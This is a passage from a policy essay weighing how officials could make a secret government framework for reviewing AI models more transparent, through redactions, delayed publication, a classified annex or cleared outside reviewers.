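Publishing a redacted version of the framework would be the quickest improvement, since the document already exists and is only seven pages long. But the officials who might be embarrassed would also choose the redactions, and they could black out nearly everything, as the White House science office did with its release to Protect Democracy. That would be harder if they had to explain each redaction, as companies must in California.

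Delaying publication works better for material that stops being sensitive. Testers can publish exercises once they have replaced them, and a report on a weakness once the developer has fixed it. The delay needs a fixed limit, because material due for release "when it is safe" may never be published. A limit of a few years would be too long for anyone to learn much about current models. Delay can't give developers fair notice, because they need the rules before the review. Its main advantage is that officials who are unsure about a detail can hold it for six months and then decide, whereas nobody can take back a disclosure, as Barr points out.

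A classified annex, like the one to the US rules on software flaws, suits a plan in which a few details are sensitive and the rest can stand alone. But officials could also move every awkward rule into the annex. A company should be able to go through a review from start to finish using only the public part. If it can't find the deadline or the way to appeal there, the annex contains too much.

Outside reviewers with security clearances, such as the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could check whatever stays secret. They would be more convincing if they could publish their general conclusions and any disagreement with the NSA without needing the agency to approve the wording. But a small developer could not learn from their approval whether its next model will need a review.
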